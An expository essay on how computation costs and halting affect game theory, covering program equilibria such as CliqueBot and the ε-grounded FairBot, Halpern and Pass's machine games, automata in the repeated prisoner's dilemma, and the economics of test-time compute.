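# The Cost of Computation in Choosing Strategies, and Why Halting Differs from Speed

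## Programs as players: halting, running time and cost

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its standard models leave out the computation a player needs to choose a strategy. This simplification is harmless for many purposes, but it causes problems when the players are computer programs, because each step of a program takes time and some programs never reach a decision. Since the 1980s, economists, computer scientists and decision theorists have studied games in which computation matters, either because it uses time or other resources or because it might not end.

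The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone), even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

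Now let each player hand in a program, and let each program read the other before it chooses. An obvious design is to run the opponent, see what it does, and do the same. In a simplified Python it takes one instruction:

```
def simulator(opponent):
    return opponent(simulator)
```

The simulator cooperates against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. Against another simulator, it never returns an action, because each simulator starts by running the other and the chain of simulations has no end. A computer a million times faster would run through the chain a million times faster but still never finish. Howard pointed this out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), using the same payoffs. The simulator is the simplest version of FairBot, the usual name for a program that cooperates if it finds that its opponent cooperates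 with it.

### Program games and CliqueBot

A program game starts from an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, each program reads the other programs' source code and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs that forms a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so no player gains by being the only one to switch programs. The term comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004).

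Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write the result of a game between programs as a single line of Python that runs each program on the other's source code and returns the pair of actions. If either program never halts (produces an output after finitely many steps), the line returns nothing. Without actions there are no payoffs, and without payoffs an equilibrium can't be defined, so the question of whether the programs halt comes before the question of how fast they run.

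A much simpler program gets the cooperation that the simulator misses. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, but the idea is older. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces it to the economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and to Howard, with Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later rediscovering it.

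Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. The most anyone can get against a defector is 1, so neither player gains by switching. This argument doesn't depend on what the new program does. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that constant programs that play a pure equilibrium of the original game form a program equilibrium too. Access to source code therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium to the prisoner's dilemma without removing mutual defection.

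A program can check whether an opponent's text matches its own without storing a full copy of itself, which would have to include a copy of the copy, and so on. Howard uses a standard trick from logic, writing the instructions once as instructions and again as stored data. The program then compares each of the two parts of the opponent's text with that data. His version in BASIC takes 37 lines. He also imagines a tournament in which five such programs and five DefectBots all play one another once. Each DefectBot scores 9 points, one from each game. Each self-recognising program scores 13, because it gets 2 points instead of 1 in each of its four games against copies.

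CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own. Suppose two programmers both choose CliqueBot, but one leaves an extra space at the end of a line. The space doesn't change how the program runs, but the texts now differ, so each program defects and each player gets 1, as if both had submitted DefectBot. Rewording causes the same problem. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate".

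Barasz and colleagues mention giving the program a list of acceptable texts, though somebody has to draw up the list in advance. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else. Either patch lets the program accept a few more opponents, but a stray space in the wrong place still makes it reject one.

### Tennenholtz's loop-free programs

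Tennenholtz avoided endless simulation by choosing a language that cannot express it. His programs consist of assignments, IF–THEN–ELSE statements, tests of whether two things are equal, and an instruction, DO, that plays an action (possibly a randomized one) and stops. The language has no loops, so every program moves only forward through its text and eventually halts. It is also easy to check a submitted program by following each branch to confirm that it reaches a DO. A player whose program fails the check gets a payoff worse than any in the game itself.

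Banning loops alone would not have prevented the regress, because the simulator has no loops. Its single instruction causes the regress by running another program. Tennenholtz's language leaves out both loops and this instruction, so a program can compare the opponent's text with another text but cannot execute it.

Tennenholtz writes that the simplified language loses no generality, and for his main theorem that seems right. The theorem concerns payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, and that give each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to (1 in the prisoner's dilemma). Every such set of payoffs results from some program equilibrium. The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which prescribes a punishment for anyone whose text differs. But the language excludes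 every program whose action depends on what the opponent would do rather than on how the opponent's program is written, which is a large loss for a designer who hopes to cooperate with strangers.

Tennenholtz addresses richer languages only in a footnote, by requiring each program to reach a DO whatever the other players submit. This requirement ensures that every program halts but doesn't limit how long it may take.

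### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Here are five properties one might want from a program in such a game, each with a tiny program that has it. Some of these programs toss coins, and they count as halting on an input only if every possible sequence of tosses leads to an answer. "Fast" means within a thousand steps.

- It halts on every input. *Reader* goes through the opponent's source code to the last character and then defects. Every source code is finite, so Reader always finishes, but no single number of steps is enough for all opponents.
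- It halts within a stated number of steps. *Counter* counts to 10³⁰ and then defects. At a billion steps a second this takes about 30 trillion years.
- It halts with probability one, meaning that the chance of its running for ever is zero. *Doubler* tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, idles for 2ⁿ steps if that took n tosses, and then defects.
- It has a finite expected running time, the average number of steps over its random choices. *Tosser* tosses a coin until it comes up heads and then defects. On average it needs two tosses.
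- It is fast on the inputs where it halts. *Picky* defects at once if the opponent's source code begins with the letter "d", and otherwise loops for ever.

| Program | Halts on every input | Halts within a stated number of steps | Halts with probability one | Finite expected running time | Fast where it halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Counter | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
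| Doubler | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Tosser | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Picky | no | no | no | no | yes |

Four of the properties can be ordered so that each implies the next. A program that halts within a stated number of steps halts on every input. A program that halts on every input has a finite expected running time on each input. A program with a finite expected running time halts with probability one, because any positive probability of running forever would make the expected running time infinite.

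The middle link is obvious for a program without randomness, since it takes a fixed, finite number of steps on a given input. If the program tosses coins, its possible runs on one input form a tree that splits in two at each toss. If every sequence of tosses leads to an answer, the tree has no infinite branch. By König's lemma, a tree that splits only two ways and has no infinite branch is finite. So there is a longest run, and the average running time cannot exceed its length.

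None of these implications holds in reverse. Reader halts on every input, but no single time limit covers all inputs. Tosser has a finite average running time but could in principle throw tails forever, an event of probability zero. Doubler stops with probability 1, but the chance that its first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the wait is then 2ⁿ steps. Each value of n therefore adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected waiting time, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes how randomness like Tosser's can also let programs that simulate each other halt, if each one acts at once with a small probability instead of running its opponent.

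Speed on the inputs where a program halts is not part of the chain, since Picky has none of the other four properties and Counter has all of them without being fast in this sense. If a program is fast wherever it halts and halts on every input, it always finishes within a thousand steps, but the halting must be established separately. The simulator answers CooperateBot and DefectBot almost instantly, so a programmer who timed it only on games that finished against simple opponents would be misled into thinking it excellent.

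In a game, then, one has to check halting for pairs of programs. Duclaux and colleagues call a set of programs mutually halting if every program in it halts when it reads any program in the set, including itself. The set containing CooperateBot, DefectBot and the simulator is not mutually halting, because one of the nine cases, the simulator reading itself, never halts.

### What the halting problem rules out

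The halting problem is to decide, from a program's text and its input, whether the program halts on that input. No program solves it in general, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. A referee therefore has no program that can always determine which entries will never answer and should be thrown out.

The proof also works in a program game. Suppose a program, Referee, could take any two programs A and B and always report correctly, after finitely many steps, whether A halts when it reads B. A player could then write a program called Contrary. When Contrary reads an opponent B, it runs Referee to find out whether B halts when it reads a copy of itself. Contrary loops forever if Referee reports that B halts, and defects and stops if Referee reports that B does not halt. When two copies of Contrary play each other, each loops if Referee reports that Contrary halts against its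 copy, and stops if Referee reports that it does not. Referee is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

So there is no general test of whether an arbitrary opponent will answer. Running an opponent that halts will eventually show that it does, but an opponent that has not halted after a billion steps may halt on the next one or never. Faster hardware shortens the wait for an opponent that halts, but waiting still cannot show that an opponent will never halt.

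A designer can still write programs that provably halt. CliqueBot halts because it only compares two finite texts. Barasz and colleagues build far more elaborate programs that halt on all inputs, but note that many of them are very far from efficient. The theorem also allows a test for a restricted class of programs, like Tennenholtz's check of every branch, or a cautious test that sometimes rejects an acceptable program.

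Cooper and colleagues take a similarly cautious approach to the related problem of detecting whether a program's action depends on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs compute, rules out a general method. So they check whether the program reads those numbers at all. A computer can carry out this check, but it wrongly flags programs that read the numbers and then ignore them.

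### Ignoring computation, capping it, or charging for it

Anyone who sets up a program game has to decide how computation will affect the payoffs. The simplest choice is to ignore it, so that a program that takes a century does as well as one that takes a second. Even then, the rules must deal with programs that never halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined unless the programs halt against each other with probability one, and they look for best replies only among programs that do. Oesterheld also allows a default, such as counting a program that never answers as a defector, which gives two simulators 1 each. This default is a mathematical stipulation, and no real referee could apply it in every case, because that would require recognising that a program will never answer.

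A referee can enforce a time limit with a clock. Howard asks for an answer within a specified time or number of steps, and the prisoner's dilemma tournament that Filan recalls entering disqualified programs that ran for too long. Such a limit rules out programs that are merely slow as well as those that would simulate forever.

A designer can also write a program that runs its opponent for at most N steps, copies the opponent's action if it has answered by then, and otherwise defects. This program always halts, but two copies of it defect against each other. Suppose each copy takes t steps to answer the other. If t were at most N, each copy would have to run all t steps of the other and also take some steps of its own, so it would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. So t is larger than N, both simulations run out of time, and both programs defect. Raising N delays this outcome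 but does not prevent it.

The remaining option is to make the payoff depend on running time. One way is to subtract a fixed amount for each step. Another, which *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) uses, is to shrink the payoff as running time grows. A time limit treats all running times below it as equally good, but here every step reduces the payoff, so the best program can change. For example, two CliqueBots might each need 1,000 steps to compare their texts. If computation is free, each player gets 2, and a player who switches to DefectBot gets 1. If each step subtracts c from the payoff, a player gets 2 − 1,000c by staying with CliqueBot and 1 − c by switching to DefectBot, which needs only one step. When c is greater than 1/999, either player does better by switching, so cooperation between the two CliqueBots is no longer an equilibrium.

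## Charging for computation: the primality game and its successors

A charge for computation can change the best program even when there is no opponent. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game. The player sees a random odd number that is n bits (binary digits) long and must decide whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000. The player can also give up for a sure $1. Trial division always halts with the right answer, so the only obstacle is the cost of running it. If computation is free, the player should always test the number and answer correctly. Halpern and Pass expect most people to give up once n is large, because the computing would cost more than the extra dollar it earns.

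A test that is always right and costs c dollars leaves the player with 2 − c dollars, so testing beats giving up as long as it costs less than $1. The $1,000 penalty doesn't affect this comparison, because a player who tests never pays it. Suppose, for illustration, that a test takes n³ steps and that a billion steps cost a dollar. Testing a 100-bit number then costs a tenth of a cent, a 500-bit number 12.5 cents, and a 1,000-bit number $1. The switching point is therefore 1,000 bits, and the player should test shorter numbers and give up on longer ones. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the switching point rises to 10,000 bits.

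The penalty does matter to a player who guesses without testing. Long numbers are rarely prime, since a random odd n-bit number is prime with probability of about 2.9/n. A player who always says "composite" therefore gets about 2 − 1,002 × 2.9/n dollars on average. This is a loss of $27 at 100 bits, but the average payoff rises above $1, the payoff for giving up, at about 2,900 bits and approaches $2 after that. So for very long numbers a blind guess beats giving up, which Halpern and Pass don't mention. The payoffs in Pass and Halpern's slides, *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, prevent this. The player gets $10 for giving up and $1,000 for a correct answer, and loses $10,000 × n for a wrong one. The penalty grows as fast as primes become rarer, so always saying "composite" loses about $28,000 on average at any length. With these payoffs a reliable test is worth running as long as it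 costs less than $990.

Players can also run a partial test. Dividing by 3, 5 and 7 identifies 54% of large odd numbers as composite. With the original payoffs, a program that answers "composite" when any of these divisions leaves no remainder, and otherwise gives up, earns about $1.54 on average, minus the cost of three divisions. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) defend such "quick-and-dirty" programs, which answer when doing so takes little computation and otherwise give up. Fully testing the numbers not divisible by 3, 5 or 7 is still worth up to $1 each.

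The player has to choose a program before seeing the number. For any given number, the best program just prints the correct answer, "prime" or "composite", without computing anything. But knowing which answer is correct takes the computation that the player wanted to avoid. In ordinary game theory, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each piece of private information the player might receive. Halpern and Pass use the primality game to show that this is no longer true when the player is charged for computation.

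### Machine games

Halpern and Pass generalize the example to what they call machine games. Each player i has private information tᵢ, such as the number to test, and chooses a Turing machine Mᵢ, the standard mathematical model of a program. The machine reads tᵢ, may toss coins, and outputs an action aᵢ. A complexity function assigns a whole number cᵢ to the run. Player i's utility depends on everyone's information, actions and complexities. The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, with machines in place of actions.

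"Complexity" here can mean running time, the amount of memory the machine uses, the size of the program, or whether the program tosses coins. It can even mean the effort of finding a new program to replace a familiar one. The results below depend heavily on which of these affects the players' utility. Utility can depend on complexity in any way, so the framework covers both subtracting an amount for each step and shrinking the payoff as time passes. It can also depend on the other players' complexities, so a player can care about being faster than a rival. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, give the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who thinks longer before pressing the buzzer is more likely to be right but also more likely to be late.

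In the basic model, a machine reads its player's private information but never the opponent's source code, so machines cannot get stuck simulating each other endlessly. A machine might still loop forever on its own. An early draft of *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) assumed that every machine halts with probability one. The 2014 version allows machines that never halt and stipulates that they output a special symbol.

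A fixed price per step makes such machines a bad choice anyway. If each step in the primality game costs c dollars, a machine with expected running time T earns at most 2 − cT on average, while giving up earns almost exactly 1. Any machine with T above roughly 1/c therefore does worse than giving up, so the best machine has a finite expected running time and halts with probability one. The same reasoning applies when two simulators face each other and pay by the step, since either player would do better switching to DefectBot. The charge gives players a reason to avoid programs that don't halt, but it doesn't make those programs halt.

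Charging for computation also upsets results that economists rely on, including the revelation principle. Under this principle, roughly, anything players can achieve in equilibrium through a trusted go-between can also be achieved in equilibrium if they truthfully tell a go-between everything they know. Halpern and Pass describe two players who each hold a long string of bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, and each player earns 1 for correctly guessing which, provided that the player sends at most k + 1 bits. If both send their first k + 1 bits, the go-between can compare them and give the right answer. Players who reported the whole string would forfeit the payoff, so full truthful reporting is never an equilibrium.

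The framework is so flexible that it risks explaining any behaviour. Halpern and Pass concede that any strategies machines can carry out can be made the best ones by charging enough for all the others. They reply that people do stick with inferior strategies because switching is a bother, and that simple charges, such as those for memory or randomness, do restrict behaviour. This reply works only if there is evidence for the charges besides the behaviour they are meant to explain.

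### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using a program that randomizes.

Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and the first player's program randomizes. Before the charge, its payoff is an average of what its moves earn against the opponent, so at least one of those moves earns at least as much alone. A program that always makes that move avoids the extra charge for randomizing, so the first player gains by switching to it. The same reasoning applies to the second player, so neither program can randomize. But two fixed moves are not in equilibrium either, because a player who isn't winning can switch to the move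 that beats the other's. So there is no equilibrium, however small the extra charge.

An equilibrium can fail to exist even without a charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and later steps incur a charge. If a program tosses fair coins and always stops within T steps, there are at most 2ᵀ equally likely sequences of tosses. If m of them lead to rock, the probability of rock is m/2ᵀ, which is never exactly one third. To get exact thirds, a program can toss twice and play rock on heads-heads, paper on heads-tails and scissors on tails-heads, starting again on tails-tails. This takes under three tosses on average. Like Tosser in the previous section, the program halts with probability one but has no limit on its running time. If each toss is a step, the chance of still tossing after 10,000 steps is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The expected charge is tiny, but a fixed move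 incurs none and does equally well against a perfectly random opponent, so there is again no equilibrium.

This hardly matters in practice. A program can toss a coin up to 10,000 times and then play rock if it still has no answer. If both players use this program, neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass also suggest that a cost of randomizing explains why players at rock-paper-scissors championships don't choose their moves uniformly at random. But they note that a player who randomizes perfectly can't expect to outscore an opponent, which would be a reason not to randomize even without that cost.

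An exact equilibrium does exist if randomizing is free, meaning that a player who picks a machine at random is charged only for running the machine picked. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many deterministic machines and finitely many possible inputs, and that players can randomize among the machines. The payoffs and probabilities in the game must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. There is no limit on the charge for running a machine.

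The proof treats each machine as a single action whose payoff already includes the charge for running it. This gives an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium in random choices by Nash's theorem. The player needs a program that picks machines with the equilibrium probabilities, so those probabilities must be computable. At least one equilibrium has computable probabilities, because the conditions for an equilibrium are a finite list of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients, and a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg implies that any such list with a solution has one in computable numbers. The program reads its coin tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, divides that range into one interval per machine, and stops once the digits determine which interval the number lies in. This program, too, halts with probability one but has no fixed limit on the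 number of tosses.

Penalizing running time can also favour randomness. In practice, randomized primality tests run much faster than deterministic ones. Halpern and Pass describe a primality game that penalizes slow programs, where only a randomized test might be fast enough to avoid the penalty. Randomizing would then be strictly better than any deterministic program, which cannot happen in ordinary game theory.

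### Tit-for-tat and the price of counting

If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for N rounds, and both know N, standard theory predicts that they never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, people cooperate quite often.

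Halpern and Pass explain this with a small charge for memory. Their payoffs differ from the ones above. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. Halpern and Pass also multiply the payoff in round m by δᵐ, where δ is between ½ and 1, so later rounds count for less. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each machine receives that move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory of its own.

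Against tit-for-tat, the best strategy when memory has no cost is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 in round N, worth 2δᴺ after discounting. But a machine has to count rounds to defect in the last one, and counting takes memory. If any use of memory costs at least 2δᴺ, the defection brings no net gain.

A machine without memory avoids the charge, but it cannot distinguish the last round from any other round that follows cooperation. If it defects in an earlier round k, it gains 2δᵏ immediately and loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates. With δ above ½, this is a net loss. Defecting at random doesn't help, because a machine that might defect in the last round is at least as likely to have defected too early. Halpern and Pass prove that for N greater than 2, two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium and cooperate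 throughout.

With δ = 0.9, the charge for memory must be at least 0.70 in a game of 10 rounds but only about 0.01 in a game of 50, because payoffs in a distant last round are worth little, not because counting to 50 is harder. Without discounting, the late defection gains 2 regardless of the game's length, so the charge must be at least 2. Halpern and Pass also consider a game in which only one player is charged for memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

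All this depends on there being no charge for running tit-for-tat. A machine that always cooperates does as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does. If there were any charge for looking at the opponent's last move and copying it, a player could do better by always cooperating, and the pair of tit-for-tat players would no longer be in equilibrium. Halpern and Pass allow further charges for computation only if machines as simple as tit-for-tat remain exempt.

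They also propose an experiment to test the explanation. Some players would see a counter showing how many rounds remain, as competitive swimmers see how many laps they have left. If those players behaved differently from the others, that would suggest that remembering the round number has a cost.

### Charging for states or capping them

Economists had already disagreed in the 1980s about whether costly computation helps cooperation. Herbert Simon had argued since the 1950s that economics should account for how people make decisions and the limits on their reasoning. Two lines of work formalized this by modeling the players as finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

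Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, charges players for each state in their automata. The game repeats forever, and each player cares first about the average payoff per round. Between automata with the same average payoff, a player prefers the one with fewer states, as if each state had a tiny maintenance fee. Tit-for-tat has two states in this model, one that cooperates and one that defects. When two copies play each other, neither enters its defecting state. A player can therefore delete that state and get the same average payoff from a one-state automaton that always cooperates, but the opponent then does better by defecting.

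The same problem affects every threat that the players never carry out. They could use the punishing states by punishing each other for a few rounds at the start. That gives a Nash equilibrium, but after those rounds each player would like to delete the punishing states. Rubinstein rules this out by requiring the automata to remain optimal at every stage of the game, and he proves that full cooperation is then impossible. With his payoffs (2 each for cooperating, 0 each for defecting, 3 and −1 when only one defects), the players either get 0 each or take turns exploiting each other, in which case their average payoffs add up to 2 instead of the 4 from cooperating. Rubinstein compares this to social institutions that decay because nobody uses them regularly.

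Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, limits the number of states an automaton can have instead of charging for them. This limit makes cooperation possible even though the game has a known last round. In a game of N rounds, an automaton needs N states, one for each round, to cooperate with a cooperating opponent for N − 1 rounds and then defect. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state before the end and go on cooperating. If the limit is below N, neither of two tit-for-tat players can switch to an automaton that defects only in the last round.

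Cooperation is also possible under much larger caps. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, gives both players at least as many states as there are rounds, enough to count to the end. As long as the cap on one player grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game, very long games still have equilibria close to full cooperation, as well as equilibria with many other outcomes. Halpern and Pass explain that in such equilibria the players make some random moves and have to remember them later, which uses up states they would need for counting. Halpern and Pass doubt that this explains why people cooperate, since the strategies are complicated and need large automata.

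Rubinstein's charge for memory destroys cooperation, while Halpern and Pass's charge protects it. Part of the difference is that Rubinstein's game has no last round, so players have nothing to count towards. The rest of the difference is that Rubinstein charges players for the state that holds the threat of punishment, whereas Halpern and Pass charge them for counting but not for the threat. To predict whether charging for memory helps cooperation, one has to know which part of a strategy uses the memory.

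The choice between charging and capping is less important. As Halpern and colleagues point out, one can always set the charges so that a player chooses an automaton with a particular number of states.

### What computing before acting is worth

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) applies the same framework to a single decision-maker, who may not know how long a program will take or whether its answer will be right. In one version of the primality problem, a correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but running a program for more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) carries a penalty of 10, which cancels the reward. Suppose the agent trusts a program's answers but thinks it has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running it is worth 10 × ⅔, or about 6.7, so the agent should run it. Passing is better only if the chance of finishing in time is below one in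 ten.

Whether a given program finishes within a million steps on a given number is a mathematical fact, so an agent who is unsure about it assigns some probability to a mathematical impossibility. Halpern and Pass accept this and let the agent consider impossible states. Without such states, the model could describe only agents who already know the result of every computation.

In this framework, information can also be valuable because it makes computing easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. The agent has time to try 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ combinations, so the chance of opening the safe is 1 in 2²⁰ and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If somebody reveals the first 20 digits, the agent can try every remaining combination and is certain to get the million. The 20 digits are therefore worth almost $1,000,000. Under the usual way of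 valuing information, they would be worth nothing, because they give no information about the secret itself.

Halpern and Pass measure the value of a faster computer in the same way, as the increase in what the agent can expect from the best available program. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a listener that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Under Halpern and Pass's assumptions, a conversation with someone giving such a proof is never worth more to the listener than a suitable increase in computing speed.

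Thinking for longer usually brings diminishing returns. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent has to guess a hidden bit, earns 1 for a correct guess, and can pay to read signals that are each right with some fixed probability. If that probability is 70% and the agent decides in advance how many signals to read, one signal gives a 70% chance of guessing correctly, three give 78% and five give 84%. At a price of 0.03 per signal, the best number is three. The agent ignores any later evidence, however strong. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. On this account, the bias is a sensible response to the cost of taking in new information.

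In these models, whoever decides how much to compute also bears the cost. But when companies sell access to AI language models, the seller often decides how much to compute and the customer pays for it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that sellers can then profit from computing too much. In its opening example, a seller can provide answers that are 70% accurate at a cost of $0.25 or 90% accurate at a cost of $1, and charges 25% above cost. Customers value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, so the better answers are worth $0.40 more to them but cost $0.75 more to produce. The seller still prefers the expensive option because it raises profit from about $0.06 to $0.25, and customers stay because the only competitor offers even worse value. The paper also includes simulations of a market for answers to school mathematics problems.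 With nine small models that generate several answers and pick the best, the total benefit to buyers and sellers at equilibrium was 16% below the achievable maximum. With three models trained to reason at length, it was only about 0.6% below. The paper proposes an auction in which sellers bid a quality and a price. The winner receives the value of its answers minus the net value that the runner-up offered, so extra computing is profitable only if it adds more value than it costs. In the nine-model simulation, the auction reduced the number of answers generated per problem from 16 to 2.

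### The cost of deciding how much to compute

Choosing the best program is a computation, and so is deciding how long to spend on that choice. If every computation carries a charge, it seems that the player should be charged for these too, then for deciding how to make them, and so on without end. Rubinstein explicitly leaves out the cost of working out which rule is best. Halpern and Pass also let players choose a machine for free, and assume the players know what each machine would cost to run. They defend this for players with enough experience or theory to understand their options. The assumption is reasonable for someone who has tested thousands of numbers for primality, but less so for someone seeing the problem for the first time.

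If the machines also computed the probabilities and utilities, and the player were charged for that, it would be unclear which decision is optimal, because a player who hasn't yet computed them has no expected utility to maximize. Halpern and Pass therefore suggest a different approach. The player starts with a few machines they understand and can choose to think. Thinking may add new machines or improve the player's estimates of how well the existing ones work and how long they take. In the primality game, a player might start with a machine that gives up and one that divides by small primes, and then discover a faster test by thinking. At any point the player can stop and use the best machine found so far.

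In later work, Halpern and Pass treat the steps of a computation as moves in the game, so a player can decide partway through whether to continue. A player who planned a long computation may learn early that the rest is unnecessary, and a well-chosen machine is already designed to stop in that case. If the players choose from a finite set of machines, an equilibrium in which their choices are also optimal partway through the computation exists whenever a Nash equilibrium does.

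Making "think" one of the options avoids the infinite regress, but only because the player is still not charged for comparing the options on the current list. The player's choice is the best on that list, and a player with a different list might reasonably choose something else. The thinking may also never end. The earlier argument that charging for each step keeps the expected running time finite assumed that the player knows the charge for using each machine. A player who always wrongly believes that one more step of thinking will be worth the charge will keep thinking and never act.

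## Two programs that simulate each other

Halpern and Pass's machines cannot read each other, so whether a machine halts depends only on that machine and its input. In a program game, whether a program halts can also depend on the opponent, as it does for the simulator.

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit the simulator. To find Alice's action, the computer runs her program on Bob's. Her program's only instruction is to run Bob's program on hers, so it waits while Bob's starts. Bob's program likewise runs Alice's program on his, which is the computation the computer started with. After n calls, n programs are waiting and none has an action to copy. A faster computer only adds waiting programs faster, because each call leaves as much work to do as there was at the start.

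The loop occurs only when both players submit simulators. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the simulator works well if Alice has to submit her program first and Bob chooses his after seeing it. Bob then knows that her program will copy his program's move, so he does best by submitting CooperateBot. If both players submit simulators, the rule "do what the other does" doesn't even determine the outcome, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it.

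Duclaux and colleagues cite this regress as their reason for studying programs that search for proofs about their opponents instead of running those opponents. But a small change to the simulator also removes the regress.

### Halting against a copy is not enough

Testing each program against a copy of itself does not rule out the problem. Alice's program and Bob's program can each halt against their own copies and still fail to halt against each other.

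Suppose Alice's program first compares the text of the opponent's program with its own. If they match, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its action. Bob writes the same program but adds a comment, which doesn't change how it runs. Each program halts immediately against an exact copy of itself. But when the two programs play each other, their texts differ, so Alice's program runs Bob's, Bob's runs Alice's, and the calls never end.

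The guess also fails if programs can only run each other and cannot compare texts. A program called Insister tosses a fair coin. On heads it cooperates, and on tails it runs its opponent repeatedly until the opponent cooperates, then cooperates too. Insister can only output "cooperate", so against a copy it needs only one simulation to finish, and the chain of simulations ends as soon as a coin comes up heads. DefectBot also halts against its copy. But when Insister plays DefectBot and tosses tails, it keeps rerunning DefectBot forever, because DefectBot never cooperates.

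A program can halt against other programs without halting against itself. One example is a program that loops forever if its opponent's text matches its own and otherwise cooperates. Two versions of this program that differ only in their comments halt against each other, but neither halts against an exact copy of itself.

### Cooperating at once with probability ε

Insister halts against its copy because each call has some chance of answering without running anything. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, builds a version of FairBot on this idea. With a small probability ε, the grounding probability, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action. In simplified Python, where `random()` gives a random number between 0 and 1, it looks like this:

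```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < ε:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

Oesterheld calls it the ε-grounded FairBot. When two copies meet, each call ends the chain with probability ε, independently of earlier calls. The chain therefore reaches n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, the chance of reaching 100 simulations is about 1 in 38,000. As n grows, (1 − ε)ⁿ falls towards zero, so the program halts with probability one.

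The innermost program in the chain cooperates. The program that called it copies that action, the next one copies it again, and so on back to the program that Alice submitted. So her program always cooperates, however long the chain, and so does Bob's. The plain simulators' rule allowed two possible answers, but this rule allows only one. If p is the probability that a copy halts and cooperates, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = 1. The outcome depends on which action the program takes when it doesn't simulate the other program. If it defected with probability ε and otherwise copied, two copies would always defect.

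The average length of the chain follows from a remark in the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*: each call leads on average to 1 − ε further calls. Those lead on average to (1 − ε)² more, and so on. The average number of simulations is therefore

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

The average number of simulations behind one player's action is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. The computer also has to run the other player's program, with its own random numbers, so a whole match takes 18 or 198 simulations on average. Some matches take much longer, since with ε = 0.01 about one chain in a hundred has at least 459 simulations. No fixed time limit covers every run, but the average is finite.

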